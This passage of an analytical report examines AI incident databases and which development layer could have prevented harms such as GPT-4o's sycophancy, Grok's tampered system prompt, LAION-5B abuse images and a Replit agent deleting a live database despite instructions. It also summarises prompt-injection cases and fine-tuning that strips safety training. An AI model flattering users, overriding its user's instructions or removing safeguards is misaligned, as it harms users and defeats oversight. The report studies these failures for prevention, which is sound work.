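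De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues include the case of Amazon's system for managing Flex delivery drivers, which dismissed people automatically, largely based on punctuality, and penalised them for delays caused by traffic and bad weather. In their view, the design put speed ahead of explanation. At least two controls could have prevented some of those dismissals: a scoring method that allowed for the weather, or a manager who reviewed each case. Attributing the incident to "the developer" doesn't help to choose between these controls, especially since Amazon both built and used the system.

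Richards and colleagues found that the developer and the deployer were the same organisation in almost 45% of the 962 incidents they analysed. Neither was known in 9.4% of incidents, and 80% of those involved deepfakes. Accountability was no more likely when the developer or deployer could be identified. Incidents in which large technology companies both built and deployed the system often drew little or no formal response, while anonymous deepfakes led to some of the strongest demands for new laws.

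When companies commented, some blamed others. After a hospital algorithm for predicting sepsis made far more errors than advertised, its developer's spokesperson said that customers could have tailored the model to their own practice. That may be true, and it would suggest that the deployer could have prevented the errors, but the developer had an obvious interest in saying so. The database's editors had tagged 163 reports as responses to 48 incidents, but 97% of those reports didn't meet the database's own definition of an official response. In the few that did, companies promised improvement without explaining what they had learned.

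### What organisations did afterwards

The measures organisations take after an incident look like better evidence, since they are presumably meant to prevent a recurrence. For *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026), Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues gathered 9,705 news articles from three incident databases. Using GPT-5-mini, they found actions taken in response in 6,893 of the articles, and the model assigned 23,994 labels, up to five per text. The researchers checked 300 texts by hand and adjusted the model's instructions until they were satisfied, but they don't report a kappa. Because they counted articles rather than incidents, a widely covered incident can appear many times.

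The researchers started from an existing taxonomy of 831 recommended measures, but 40% of the labels needed categories it lacked. The new categories include switching off features, lawsuits and regulatory orders, compensation, and flat denial. Many of these could not have prevented the original harm. Denial doesn't change the system, and fines and compensation come after the incident, though a fine may deter other lawyers from citing invented cases and compensation may be fair to a victim.

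The fix a company chooses after an incident doesn't prove where the incident could have been prevented either. Air Canada suspended its chatbot after a dispute that cost it a US$482 refund. That stops the chatbot from making another mistake, but it doesn't show which narrower control would have been enough. After disturbing videos appeared in its app for children, YouTube removed more than 50 channels, put age limits on some content, stopped running advertisements on millions of videos and introduced automated detection. It took these measures together, so nobody can tell from the list which one, if any, would have kept the videos out.

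The organisation that responds may also have been unable to prevent the harm. When AI-generated nude images of pupils circulated at a New Jersey high school, parents demanded action and the principal promised to raise awareness, although the incident had happened outside school, in the summer. A reviewer who classified the incident based on the response would assign it to the school's procedures, without considering whether the makers of the image tool could have blocked the request.

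### Translating the results into the six layers

The table gives the nearest layer for each study's main categories. Numbers in brackets are counts of incidents, or of tasks for the workplace study.

| Study | Category | Nearest layer |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Data collection (86), poor training data (25) | Pretraining |
| | Hallucination (56), weakness to adversarial prompts (19), failed guardrails (13) | Post-training or tooling |
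| | Failure to meet contextual norms (36) | Post-training or system prompt |
| | Release failures (9) | Interface or provider's process |
| | Improper professional use (23) | Tooling, interface or deployer's process |
| | Malicious use (198), undisclosed or unwelcome use (80) | Does not translate |
| Allmendinger and colleagues | Capability (1,107) | Any of the first four layers |
| | Human interaction (472) | Interface, or any layer that could block misuse |
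| | Wider systems (315) | Does not translate |
| Pittaras and McGregor's taxonomy | Generalisation failure (68), distributional bias (39) | Pretraining or post-training |
| | Unsafe exposure or access (47) | Tooling or interface |
| | Lack of transparency (42) | Does not translate |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Who caused it, intent, timing | Does not translate |
| Paul and Nandy | Retrieval, tools, coordination, connections (119) | Tooling |
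| | Generated text (31) | Post-training or tooling |
| de Miguel Velázquez and colleagues | Developers (293) | Any layer the developer controls |
| | Other causes (85) | Does not translate |
| Richards and colleagues | Developer and deployer | Does not translate; shows who held the layers |
| Popchanovska and colleagues | Technical and operational fixes | Layer of the response only |
| | Legal action, compensation, denial | Does not translate |

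Very few of these findings match a single layer clearly. Of the 557 codes Li and colleagues assigned, only the 111 about data do. Many of those concern privacy or copyright complaints about the data collection itself, so the harm occurred at the same layer where it could have been prevented. Paul and Nandy's figure for tooling is the only other clear match, but their selection rules favoured that result.

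Invented court citations show why the rest is hard to convert. Li and colleagues coded these incidents as both hallucination and improper use, because the harm required both a false output and a lawyer who didn't check it. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues attributed them to the AI producing imaginative output when lawyers wanted practical output. Under the working rule, the code also depends on which citation checks were available at the time, and none of these studies recorded that.

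### Studies that come closer to coding preventability

Some newer studies group failures by what would have stopped them. Under the instructions in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026), two failures by coding agents belong in the same group only if the same specific mechanism would detect or prevent both. Advice such as "be more careful" doesn't count as a mechanism. The annotator then picks the failure whose prevention would most have improved the outcome, assuming the safeguard had been there from the start. This is very close to the working rule's test of whether a control would have worked. But the failures come from coding sessions that went badly for the user, not from public harms, and the test doesn't cover foreseeability or who should have added the safeguard.

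*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) sorts public incidents into 12 categories of breakdown between people and agents, and separates some of them by what the user could have done. It distinguishes cases where nobody intervened in time from cases where the intervention or handover itself failed, which matters for the interface layer. An incident can belong to several categories, and the reports seldom contained enough consistent detail for finer ones. *The Agent Incident Registry* records which guardrails existed, whether the agent or an attacker got past them, and what was fixed. These records can inform judgements about prevention.

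Allmendinger and colleagues, who have the largest collection, deliberately excluded part of that judgement. Under their codebook, coders record whether somebody misused a system but not whether the misuse was reasonably foreseeable, which they treat as a legal question. This makes the coding more consistent but leaves out one of the three tests that the working rule needs.

Paul and Nandy came closest to testing prevention directly. They built a system with six components, introduced one fault for each of the 23 kinds of failure they had found, and ran every scenario 100 times with and without each safeguard. Checks on the quality of what passed between components caught 73% of the silent failures, in which the system appears healthy while giving wrong answers. Strict rules on data formats removed 92% of the failures at the connections between components. These were artificial faults in a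 single test system, and Paul and Nandy warn that results in live products will vary.

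## How far can counts of public incidents be trusted?

Most of the studies above counted entries in public databases. The warning from Mengesha and colleagues about raw counts can be written as N = E × h × r, where N is the number of recorded incidents, E is the number of uses (the exposure), h is the share of uses that cause harm, and r is the share of harms that reach the database. For most kinds of AI harm, researchers know only N. If N rises, the systems may have become more dangerous, gained users, or attracted more journalists. A count also gives little information about causes, which a reviewer needs to know to assign an incident to a layer.

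### What reaches the news

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a harm and a database entry. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise that AI contributed to it, and make a record that survives. The record then has to reach a person who will report it, the database has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition. If half of the harms that reached each filter passed it, only one in 64 would enter the database.

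Some harms are far more likely than others to enter incident databases. A US chatbot that produces something shocking and goes viral will probably be recorded. By contrast, Mengesha and colleagues imagine a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people in certain postcodes. None of the people affected can afford to pursue a claim, no journalist covers the story, and the lender eventually replaces the system without anyone having identified the pattern. Allmendinger and colleagues likewise warn that the databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies.

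Slow harms are also easy to miss. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that emotional dependence and subtle persuasion rarely produce a single event to report. None of the study's records contains a child's own account. MIT's tracker rates incidents one at a time, so it can't capture harms that build up across many events, such as job losses.

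Collecting reports from sources other than the news changes which harms are missing. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) used posts on X to find cases of AI systems apparently pursuing aims that their users hadn't given them. Relying on these posts favours dramatic behaviour seen by people who understand the technology, use X and are free to post, so developers bound by confidentiality are mostly absent.

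### One registry, several answers

The Agent Incident Registry shows how much selection can affect a carefully documented collection. A search of 17 kinds of source, including court records and security advisories, found 602 candidate events involving AI agents, which came to 487 records by September 2026 after duplicates were merged. The registry records real harm only if an actual person or organisation suffered a consequence, which was true of 184 records (38%).

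| How the event came to light | Records | With real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability reported by its finder or the vendor | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Real harm occurred in 179 of the 202 records in the first two rows, but in only 5 of the 285 in the last two. The overall figure of 38% therefore mostly reflects how many events of each kind the compilers found. If researchers and vendors had published half as many reports, with the same share involving real harm, the figure would have been about 53%, although the agents would have been no more dangerous.

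The main estimate in *The Agent Incident Registry* is that 24% of incidents involved real harm, or 81 of 336 records. It covers only records in which a generative AI agent itself took the action. The largest source, an independent security-research site, contributed 75 of these records, none with real harm. Removing that site raises the estimate to 31%, and removing the ten largest sources raises it to 40%.

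Selection can also produce a convincing but false pattern. Among the 336 records, real harm occurred in 54% of those involving fully autonomous agents and 8% of those involving assistants. But more than half of the records on fully autonomous agents came from real attacks or unprovoked failures, compared with 7 of the 83 on assistants. When the compilers repeated the comparison across all 487 records and gave each group the same mix of disclosure routes, the shares were 45% and 42%. Autonomy may still affect how often harm occurs, but the size of that effect can't be measured from these records.

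The compilers work for a company that sells agent-security products and would benefit if agents looked dangerous. They disclose this as a conflict of interest that bears on which events they collected and how they labelled them. A second person reviewed every label but could see the original, so there is no independent measure of how often two labellers would agree. The compilers argue against using their figures as failure rates or to rank vendors, which is reassuring about their analysis but less so about their choice of records.

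### The missing denominator

Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate the unknown terms for one harm. They considered conversations in which people in the US sought support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and asked how often the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The AI Incident Database had 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025.

OpenAI has published figures on how many users show signs of suicidal planning and how often its models respond badly. Mengesha and colleagues combined these with estimates of US chatbot use to estimate that about 4 million conversations showed such signs in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. By their estimate, chatbots responded badly in about 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 (60%) and 4 million in 2025 (33%), so the number of bad responses rose by about two-thirds even as the rate fell.

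Reporting must have increased too, because these figures imply 0.8 database entries per million bad responses in 2024 and 3 per million in 2025. The sixfold rise thus came from more use and more reporting, while the chatbots were getting safer per conversation. Anyone relying on the count alone would have thought the models' safeguards were getting worse.

These estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's failure rates to every company's chatbots. OpenAI also measured those rates on especially challenging conversations, so bad responses are probably rarer overall. After allowing for uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues estimated a 59% probability that use had risen while harm per use had fallen, and a 10% probability that harm per use had risen. In the remaining 32% of their simulations, the trend was too unclear to classify.

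Reporting rates can also fall. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, points out that public attention increases reports as use grows, but individual incidents may get less coverage once the technology becomes routine. According to the paper, under-reporting probably outweighs the effect of attention.

The missing denominator also makes it harder to compare layers. Suppose two retailers' AI assistants each pay out ten fraudulent refunds a year. The first assistant attempts 1,000, and a check in the refund function blocks 990. The second attempts ten, and nothing blocks them. A database would show ten incidents for each, even though the first retailer mainly needs a better model and the second needs a check.

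To tell the two apart, an analyst has to know how often the model fails and how often a failure leads to harm. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) explains that this takes either tests with known error rates or logs of failures caught before they took effect. Deployers may have such logs, but public databases generally don't include them.

### The missing causes

Even a perfect sample of incidents would be hard to sort by layer, because public reports leave out so much. Ezell and colleagues list the information an investigator would need, and much of it is directly relevant to a particular layer. The model version helps to show whether the developer had already trained a safer model. The system prompt shows what the deployer told the model to do, and the tool permissions show whether an agent had access it didn't need.

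In the Agent Incident Registry, the field for tool access is "unknown" in all 487 records. The sources for 390 records don't establish whether a control worked, so the registry's statistics leave out control outcomes, although these would be the most useful data on prevention.

Incidents with different causes can look alike from outside, as two sudden changes in chatbot behaviour showed in 2025. In April, an OpenAI update made ChatGPT overly flattering. In May, xAI's chatbot Grok began to bring up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. OpenAI attributed its problem to a combination of training changes, and xAI attributed Grok's to an edit of the system prompt. Without those explanations, a reviewer could easily have assigned either incident to the wrong layer. Even OpenAI was unsure, and wrote only that its changes "may have played a part".

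Evidence can also be deleted before anyone asks for it. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept prompts and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a violation of its rules. OpenAI and Anthropic also let some customers choose to have nothing retained. These limits protect privacy, but an investigator who learns of an incident from a lawsuit a year later may find that the records are gone.

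### Which layers this hides

Missing causes most affect the counts for pretraining and post-training, because developers make choices about data, feedback and testing internally, and outsiders see only the finished model. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that made offensive remarks about minority groups. The AI Incident Database lists skewed data as the cause, but the developer's records might show that the instructions given to human raters had skewed their feedback, which would make it a post-training problem.

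Public incident records also miss most cases where a control worked, and they miss some kinds more than others. Under its rule on near harm, the AI Incident Database includes cases that people outside the product stopped, but usually not cases that the product's own safeguards stopped. Counting the successes there would therefore make human checks look better than automated ones.

The last steps before a harm are the easiest to see, because they involve people journalists and courts can question. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* adds to this imbalance by coding only the failure closest to the harm. Hindsight can also make that failure look more avoidable than it was. Counts therefore probably overstate the role of the interface and of deployers' procedures. The public record seldom allows anyone to check whether training caused the unexplained cases.

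### Aviation's version of the problem

Voluntary aviation safety reports have been collected for fifty years, but they aren't used to estimate how often things go wrong. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) funds the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others report in confidence. The FAA generally waives penalties for accidental violations if the person reports within ten days and has no recent violations on file. The system received 106,087 reports in 2023 alone, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The AI Incident Database has gathered fewer than 2,000 entries since it began.

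Despite that volume, NASA warns that the reports aren't a random sample. It receives several thousand each year about aircraft straying from their assigned altitude, which could be more than half of all such events or only a small fraction. An older version of the warning, in NASA's *Cockpit Resource Management (CRM) Issues* (2009), adds that near-collisions may seem more common in one area because pilots there are more willing to report them. The FAA advises against using the data to study distributions or trends, but considers that it could be very effective for identifying hazards.

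The aviation system is better than AI databases at explaining what happened. Accidents go to a separate investigative body, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*, so the reports mainly concern errors and near misses. Two reports from August 2008 describe an airliner descending towards Honolulu at 280 knots when it should have been below 250. The captain noticed, took the controls and landed normally. He blamed the first officer's attitude. The first officer reported that he had set the speed by hand and forgotten, so the aircraft didn't slow down automatically as he was used to.

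NASA doesn't investigate such accounts, and either pilot could be wrong. Still, the accounts describe a confusing feature of the controls and a human check that worked, in an event too minor to reach the news. Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted system for recording near misses in AI. Mandatory reporting could fill part of the gap, but laws that cover only serious harm would still miss events like this one.

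### What the records can support

One well-documented incident is enough to show that a failure mechanism exists. The Agent Incident Registry contains 92 failures with no attacker, such as agents running destructive commands or publishing things nobody had asked them to. The registry compares these with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 security tests for AI agents. Every test plants a malicious instruction in the output of a tool, so an agent could pass them all and still delete a user's files unprompted. That gap exists however common such failures are. Absence from the databases is weaker evidence that a mechanism is impossible, especially if it would cause only a rare catastrophe.

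A count can also set a minimum for the true number of incidents if someone has checked the entries. For the self-harm question, Mengesha and colleagues' search of the OECD monitor returned 77 full matches for 2025. Removing duplicates and articles about general patterns left three individual cases. Comparing two years can also be informative if the reporting rate r stays the same, because r then cancels out of the ratio. Changes in news coverage or in what editors search for make that condition hard to meet.

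Even without knowing how common incidents are, we can compare individual cases to see which control might have helped in each. In July 2025, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database, although its user had repeatedly told it not to make changes. There was no attacker, so a filter for malicious text would not have helped, but denying the agent permission to delete the database would have worked even if it ignored its instructions. EchoLeak, the Microsoft Copilot vulnerability, also involved an AI agent with access to valuable data, but the danger came from instructions hidden in an email, so a filter on incoming text could have helped.

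## Which harms could training have prevented?

Pretraining largely determines what a model can do, while post-training mostly changes how readily it uses those abilities. The difference matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can train it further. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' inner workings, relays the argument that safety training is often only a "wrapper" around abilities the model still has. A little more training can remove the wrapper, but it is harder to add an ability the model never learned, at least in some cases.

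### Keeping knowledge out of a model

A developer can filter training data by removing documents about a dangerous subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained several language models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same data. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). As a proxy for dangerous knowledge, they measured the models' knowledge of related facts that are fairly harmless in themselves.

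The filter searched for technical terms on a blocklist. The stricter version dropped every document that contained at least two of them, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In a milder version, a small classifier rechecked the flagged documents from the final phase of training and kept the harmless ones. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. On the filtered subject, they scored no better than chance when they couldn't compare possible answers. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text, over 10,000 steps. The filtering held up throughout, whereas safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. Even fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly weakened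 one of those safeguards, circuit breaking, but it didn't affect the filtered models' scores.

Anyone who can run 10,000 training steps can run more at little extra cost, so the main obstacle may be finding good text to train on. The datasets and tests behind the experiment cost more than $200,000, according to the people who made them. Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information it is given. The filtered models did well when a question came with a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking, which disrupts how a model processes a harmful topic, helped against supplied passages, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and a supplied passage together.

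More recently, Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as the unwanted subject because their models, with up to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have dangerous abilities. The largest one predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When whole documents were filtered, the figure was about one thirtieth. The token-filtered model scored around chance on medical exams, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging, though commercial models are far larger than those tested.

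A general assistant with no medical knowledge would fail the working rule's feasibility test. But few customers would miss detailed knowledge of how to engineer a pathogen, although some vaccine researchers would.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as being abusive or going along with harmful requests. Other teams found that filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to manipulate. This limits what filtering could have done about many of the incidents described so far, because a chatbot doesn't need specialist knowledge to insult someone or invent a court case.

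### Abuse images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a list of 5.8 billion links to captioned images on the public web, compiled by the nonprofit LAION. Developers used parts of it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. A Stanford Internet Observatory study, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023), reported that the dataset included child sexual abuse material. Thiel mainly compared digital fingerprints of the images with those of known abuse material, so the researchers didn't have to view it (Stanford Internet Observatory, *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*). 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* gives the totals as 3,226 suspected items, of which outside organisations confirmed 1,008.

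LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023 and released a cleaned version in August 2024. It removed 2,236 links with help from child-protection organisations. LAION (2024) treats this number as an upper limit on working links because many were probably dead.

None of this changed the models developers had already trained. Runway ML released Stable Diffusion 1.5 in October 2022. It stayed on the model-sharing site Hugging Face until late August 2024, when Runway removed it, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Other sites still appeared to offer it when the child-safety nonprofit Thorn reviewed the case in *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024).

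Using these images for training is a harm in itself, because it makes further use of a record of a child's abuse. This harm belongs under pretraining. LAION had foreseen the problem, since it described its filters for such material in August 2021. Better checks were feasible, because child-protection organisations kept lists of fingerprints of known abuse images.

The choice of fingerprint list made a large difference. Fingerprints from the Internet Watch Foundation, which LAION already worked with when the scandal broke, matched only 18 links. Those from the Canadian Centre for Child Protection matched 1,129, and Thiel's own matched 1,714, with some overlap. A control recorded as "check against known material" could therefore be one that would have missed almost everything. These were the lists as they stood in 2024, and earlier versions may have been shorter.

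Offenders have also used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to make new abuse images, and it's much less clear that cleaner data would have stopped them. According to Thorn, a general-purpose model can become capable of this either by learning from abuse images in its training data or by combining what it learned from adult sexual content and from ordinary pictures of children. Removing 2,236 links addresses only the first route. The versions most popular with offenders were also ones that other people had trained further on adult sexual content. Thorn therefore judges that careful data cleaning by the original developers was essential, but would have had a limited effect unless those people had cleaned their data too.

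Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested a far more drastic filter, which removes every picture of a child. For ethical and legal reasons, they used pictures of children wearing glasses as a stand-in for abuse images. They compared more than 20 automated ways of detecting children. The best one found 94% of the pictures of children in one dataset but wrongly flagged 35% of the other pictures.

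The pictures that filtering misses matter because a user can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability r, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ, which soon approaches 1 unless r is tiny. With the filtered models, at most a dozen attempts gave a 95% chance of success. A short period of further training restored the ability almost completely. Even perfect filtering wouldn't prevent that. Creţu and colleagues showed this by teaching an existing model to draw a Pokémon character created after the model's original training.

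These results seem to conflict with those of *Deep Ignorance*, perhaps because the two filters removed very different things. A model can relearn what a child looks like from ordinary photographs, but relearning specialist biology probably takes a large body of text that is expensive to collect.

For an open model, pretraining doesn't count as a layer that could have prevented synthetic abuse images. Filtering the training data offers a little more protection when a company keeps the model on its own servers, since most customers can't retrain it and the company can add other barriers. The remaining candidate for an open model is the developer's decision to publish the weights, which counts as organisational process. Withholding the weights in 2022 might have prevented a good deal of harm, but it would prevent less now because other open image models are available and nobody can recall the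 copies.

### "Nudify" tools built on open models

Much the same is true of "nudify" tools, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake sexual images. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) identified 24,105 such images and videos on one board of the anonymous forum 4chan over 41 days in early 2026. Almost 56% showed people who weren't celebrities, compared with under 5% in earlier studies. A commercial detector attributed about 42% of the images to the Stable Diffusion family of open models and 66.5% of the videos to Wan, another open model. Open models clearly play a large part, although these attributions are estimates and one forum can't represent every user of these tools.

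To prevent deepfake nudes through training, a developer would have to filter sexual images out of the training data. Filtering out pictures of the victims wouldn't help, since the user supplies the photograph. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2 used a classifier to remove the most explicit images, but Creţu and colleagues cite later work in which the model still produced sexual content. Many developers have filtered less than that. *Popular image generation models are creating deepfake nudes* (2026), by the think tank ISD, reports that ISD's Leonie Oehmig told the magazine WIRED that many image models learned from sexual images and can therefore produce them unless companies add safeguards.

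People can also add back material that a developer leaves out of training. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counted 34,440 image-model variants tagged "Celebrity" on one model-sharing site, and the tags "sex" or "sexy" appeared among them more than 5,000 times. So if the tool in the New Jersey school case ran on an open model, better filtering by that model's developer would probably not have protected the pupils for long.

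The operator of a nudify app could prevent the harm at a later layer, but it makes money by producing the harmful images. Safety advice won't stop it, though a ban such as the EU's might. Grok's image editing differs because one company controlled both the model and the product.

### Personal and copyrighted data

Disputes over personal and copyrighted data are the incidents that could most often have been prevented at pretraining. In May 2024, Hye Jung Han of Human Rights Watch contacted LAION about pictures that might expose private information about children, and Human Rights Watch supplied 399 links. LAION could confirm the problem for only some of them, but it removed every link that matched.

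Removing personal details before training usually works, because a model can't repeat an address it has never seen. Someone could restore the address through fine-tuning, but only if they already had it. However, a model with web search can look up an address that is still online, which is the same weakness O'Brien and colleagues found with supplied passages.

Whether changes to training could have prevented a copyright harm depends on what the owner objects to. If it's the copying itself, buying a licence or leaving the work out of the training data prevents the harm entirely, whatever anyone later does with the model. Filtering the data should also help when the objection is that a model reproduces a particular picture. Thorn points to research in which image models memorised individual training images, and to a continuing debate over whether such a model counts as a copy of its training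 data. Filtering helps much less when an artist objects to imitations of their style, because anyone with an open model and examples of the artist's work can train the model to imitate it.

A reviewer also has to judge whether licensing or removal was feasible at a proportionate cost, which is often part of the dispute. If it was feasible, the reviewer codes the incident as pretraining.

### The GPT-4o update

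Filtering does little to change how a model treats its users, which depends more on post-training. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, is an unusually well-documented post-training failure. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes an exchange, reported by Bloomberg, in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger at the request of someone pretending to have an eating disorder.

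OpenAI published two accounts of GPT‑4o's sycophancy within about a week. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* briefly explains that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) discusses the training in detail.

In post-training, OpenAI first trains a model on examples of ideal responses. It then uses reinforcement learning, scoring the model's answers to prompts with several reward signals and training the model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape how the model behaves.

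For the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can also favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably made the model more sycophantic.

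Suppose a frank answer scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. The frank answer wins if only the main signal counts, but if the two signals count equally, the flattering answer wins by 7.5 to 6 on average. Training then pushes the model towards flattery, even though the main signal hasn't changed.

OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but that work wasn't yet part of the release process. In A/B tests, which compare a new version with the old one on a small number of users, those who tried the update seemed to like it. This was weak reassurance, because the new training signal had also rewarded the model for pleasing users.

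The experts who try out each model by hand were not specifically told to look for sycophancy. Some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed those impressions against good test results and released the update because the trial users had responded well. It later described that decision as "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were then using ChatGPT each week, but neither account includes an estimate of how many of them the update harmed.

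Under the working rule, the GPT-4o sycophancy incident is coded as post-training. The problem was foreseeable, because OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while and its published principles for model behaviour already discouraged it. Testing for sycophancy was also feasible, and the company began adding such a test to its release process after the rollback. With a test in place earlier, it could have found the problem and adjusted the reward signals before release.

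The previous version also serves as a rough matched control. Going back to it gave more balanced responses, which is good evidence that the update caused the problem but doesn't show which of the changes was responsible.

A release rule could also have stopped the update. OpenAI has since decided that problems with a model's behaviour should block a launch, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions and other results look good. The last qualifying layer is therefore OpenAI's release process.

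Acting on the testers' doubts would probably have been a less reliable safeguard than a sycophancy test. Testers may have vague doubts about many updates that turn out fine, and "slightly off" sounds more like a warning in hindsight than it did then. But a test also helps only if someone acts on a bad result. At the time, OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block launches.

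The system prompt probably doesn't qualify. The Sunday-night change helped, but OpenAI still went on to replace the model.

### Why so few incidents get a pretraining code

Pretraining is seldom the main code assigned to an incident, except in disputes over the data itself. This probably reflects a real pattern in part, because many harms come from propensities or from abilities that ordinary users want, and filtering pretraining data is a poor control for either. With open models, filtering often fails even when the unwanted ability is narrow.

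Li and colleagues coded the failure closest to the harm, which also affects the result. When somebody uses an image generator to make a fake nude, news stories describe what the person did and seldom mention which pictures the model was trained on.

Even a reviewer who looked for a pretraining cause would usually have little evidence to examine. Thiel could check LAION-5B because LAION had published its list of links. LAION points out that many developers, including some that publish their models' weights, don't disclose their training data, so outsiders can't check it in the same way. Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) treats the LAION-5B case as an extreme example of developers not having, or not sharing, clear records of what they train on.

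O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had publicly mentioned filtering harmful content from their pretraining data. None gave precise details of what it had removed, how much, or how it had judged the results.

An open dataset can look worse than a closed one just because people can inspect it. If a company had trained a private model on the same abuse images, the databases would probably list only what users did with the model, not the training data. Post-training failures can be easier to notice. Users complained about GPT-4o within days, and OpenAI could compare it with the previous version. Outsiders have no such comparison when a filter is missing. They can see that a model has an ability, but they can't tell whether the developer never considered removing it, tried and failed, or decided that customers needed it.

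To assign a case to pretraining with confidence, a reviewer would need to know what the data contained and how a model trained without the relevant data would behave. O'Brien and colleagues released both their filtered and unfiltered models, so anyone can make that comparison for one subject. For a commercial model, only the developer could make the comparison, and it would have to pay for a second pretraining run.

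## Which harms could the system prompt or the interface have prevented?

A developer who suspects that a line in the system prompt caused a problem can delete it and rerun the same conversation, which costs far less than repeating pretraining. xAI's chatbot Grok had two public failures in 2025, and xAI ran this test after one of them. The faulty text was in the system prompt both times, but a control at that layer could probably have prevented only one of the failures.

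### An unauthorised edit

Grok has an account on the social network X, where it replies publicly to users who tag it. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody changed the system prompt for those replies. xAI said in a statement, quoted in Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy*, that the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The statement doesn't include the added text or identify who wrote it. Grok then brought up violence against white South African farmers when users asked about baseball, video games and a photo from a dog show.

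xAI fixed the problem the same day, and the replies seemed to have stopped by Thursday, according to the Associated Press' *Elon Musk’s AI company says Grok chatbot focus on South Africa’s racial politics was ‘unauthorized’* (2025). The fix was to restore the earlier prompt, as The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) explains. xAI also promised to publish its prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

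An extra instruction in the prompt would not have been a reliable safeguard, because anyone who could edit the prompt could also delete the instruction. xAI needed better change control, so that no edit could go live until a second person approved it. The company already had a review process for prompt changes, but xAI said the process "was circumvented" (Bloomberg Law, *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches*, 2025).

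The failure was foreseeable because something similar had happened in February. Without asking anyone for confirmation, an xAI employee had added a line to Grok's system prompt telling it to ignore sources claiming that Donald Trump or Elon Musk, who owns xAI, spreads misinformation. Users, who could read the prompt, found the line, and xAI removed it. The xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said afterwards that "the system is working as it should" (Fortune, 2025), but users had caught the change only after it went live.

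Training Grok to resist such an instruction is a less convincing control. A developer wants its model to follow the system prompt, and it would be hard to train the model to reject only the edits that management hadn't approved. The May incident is therefore coded under xAI's organisational process, even though the fault was in the prompt.

### Instructions that backfired

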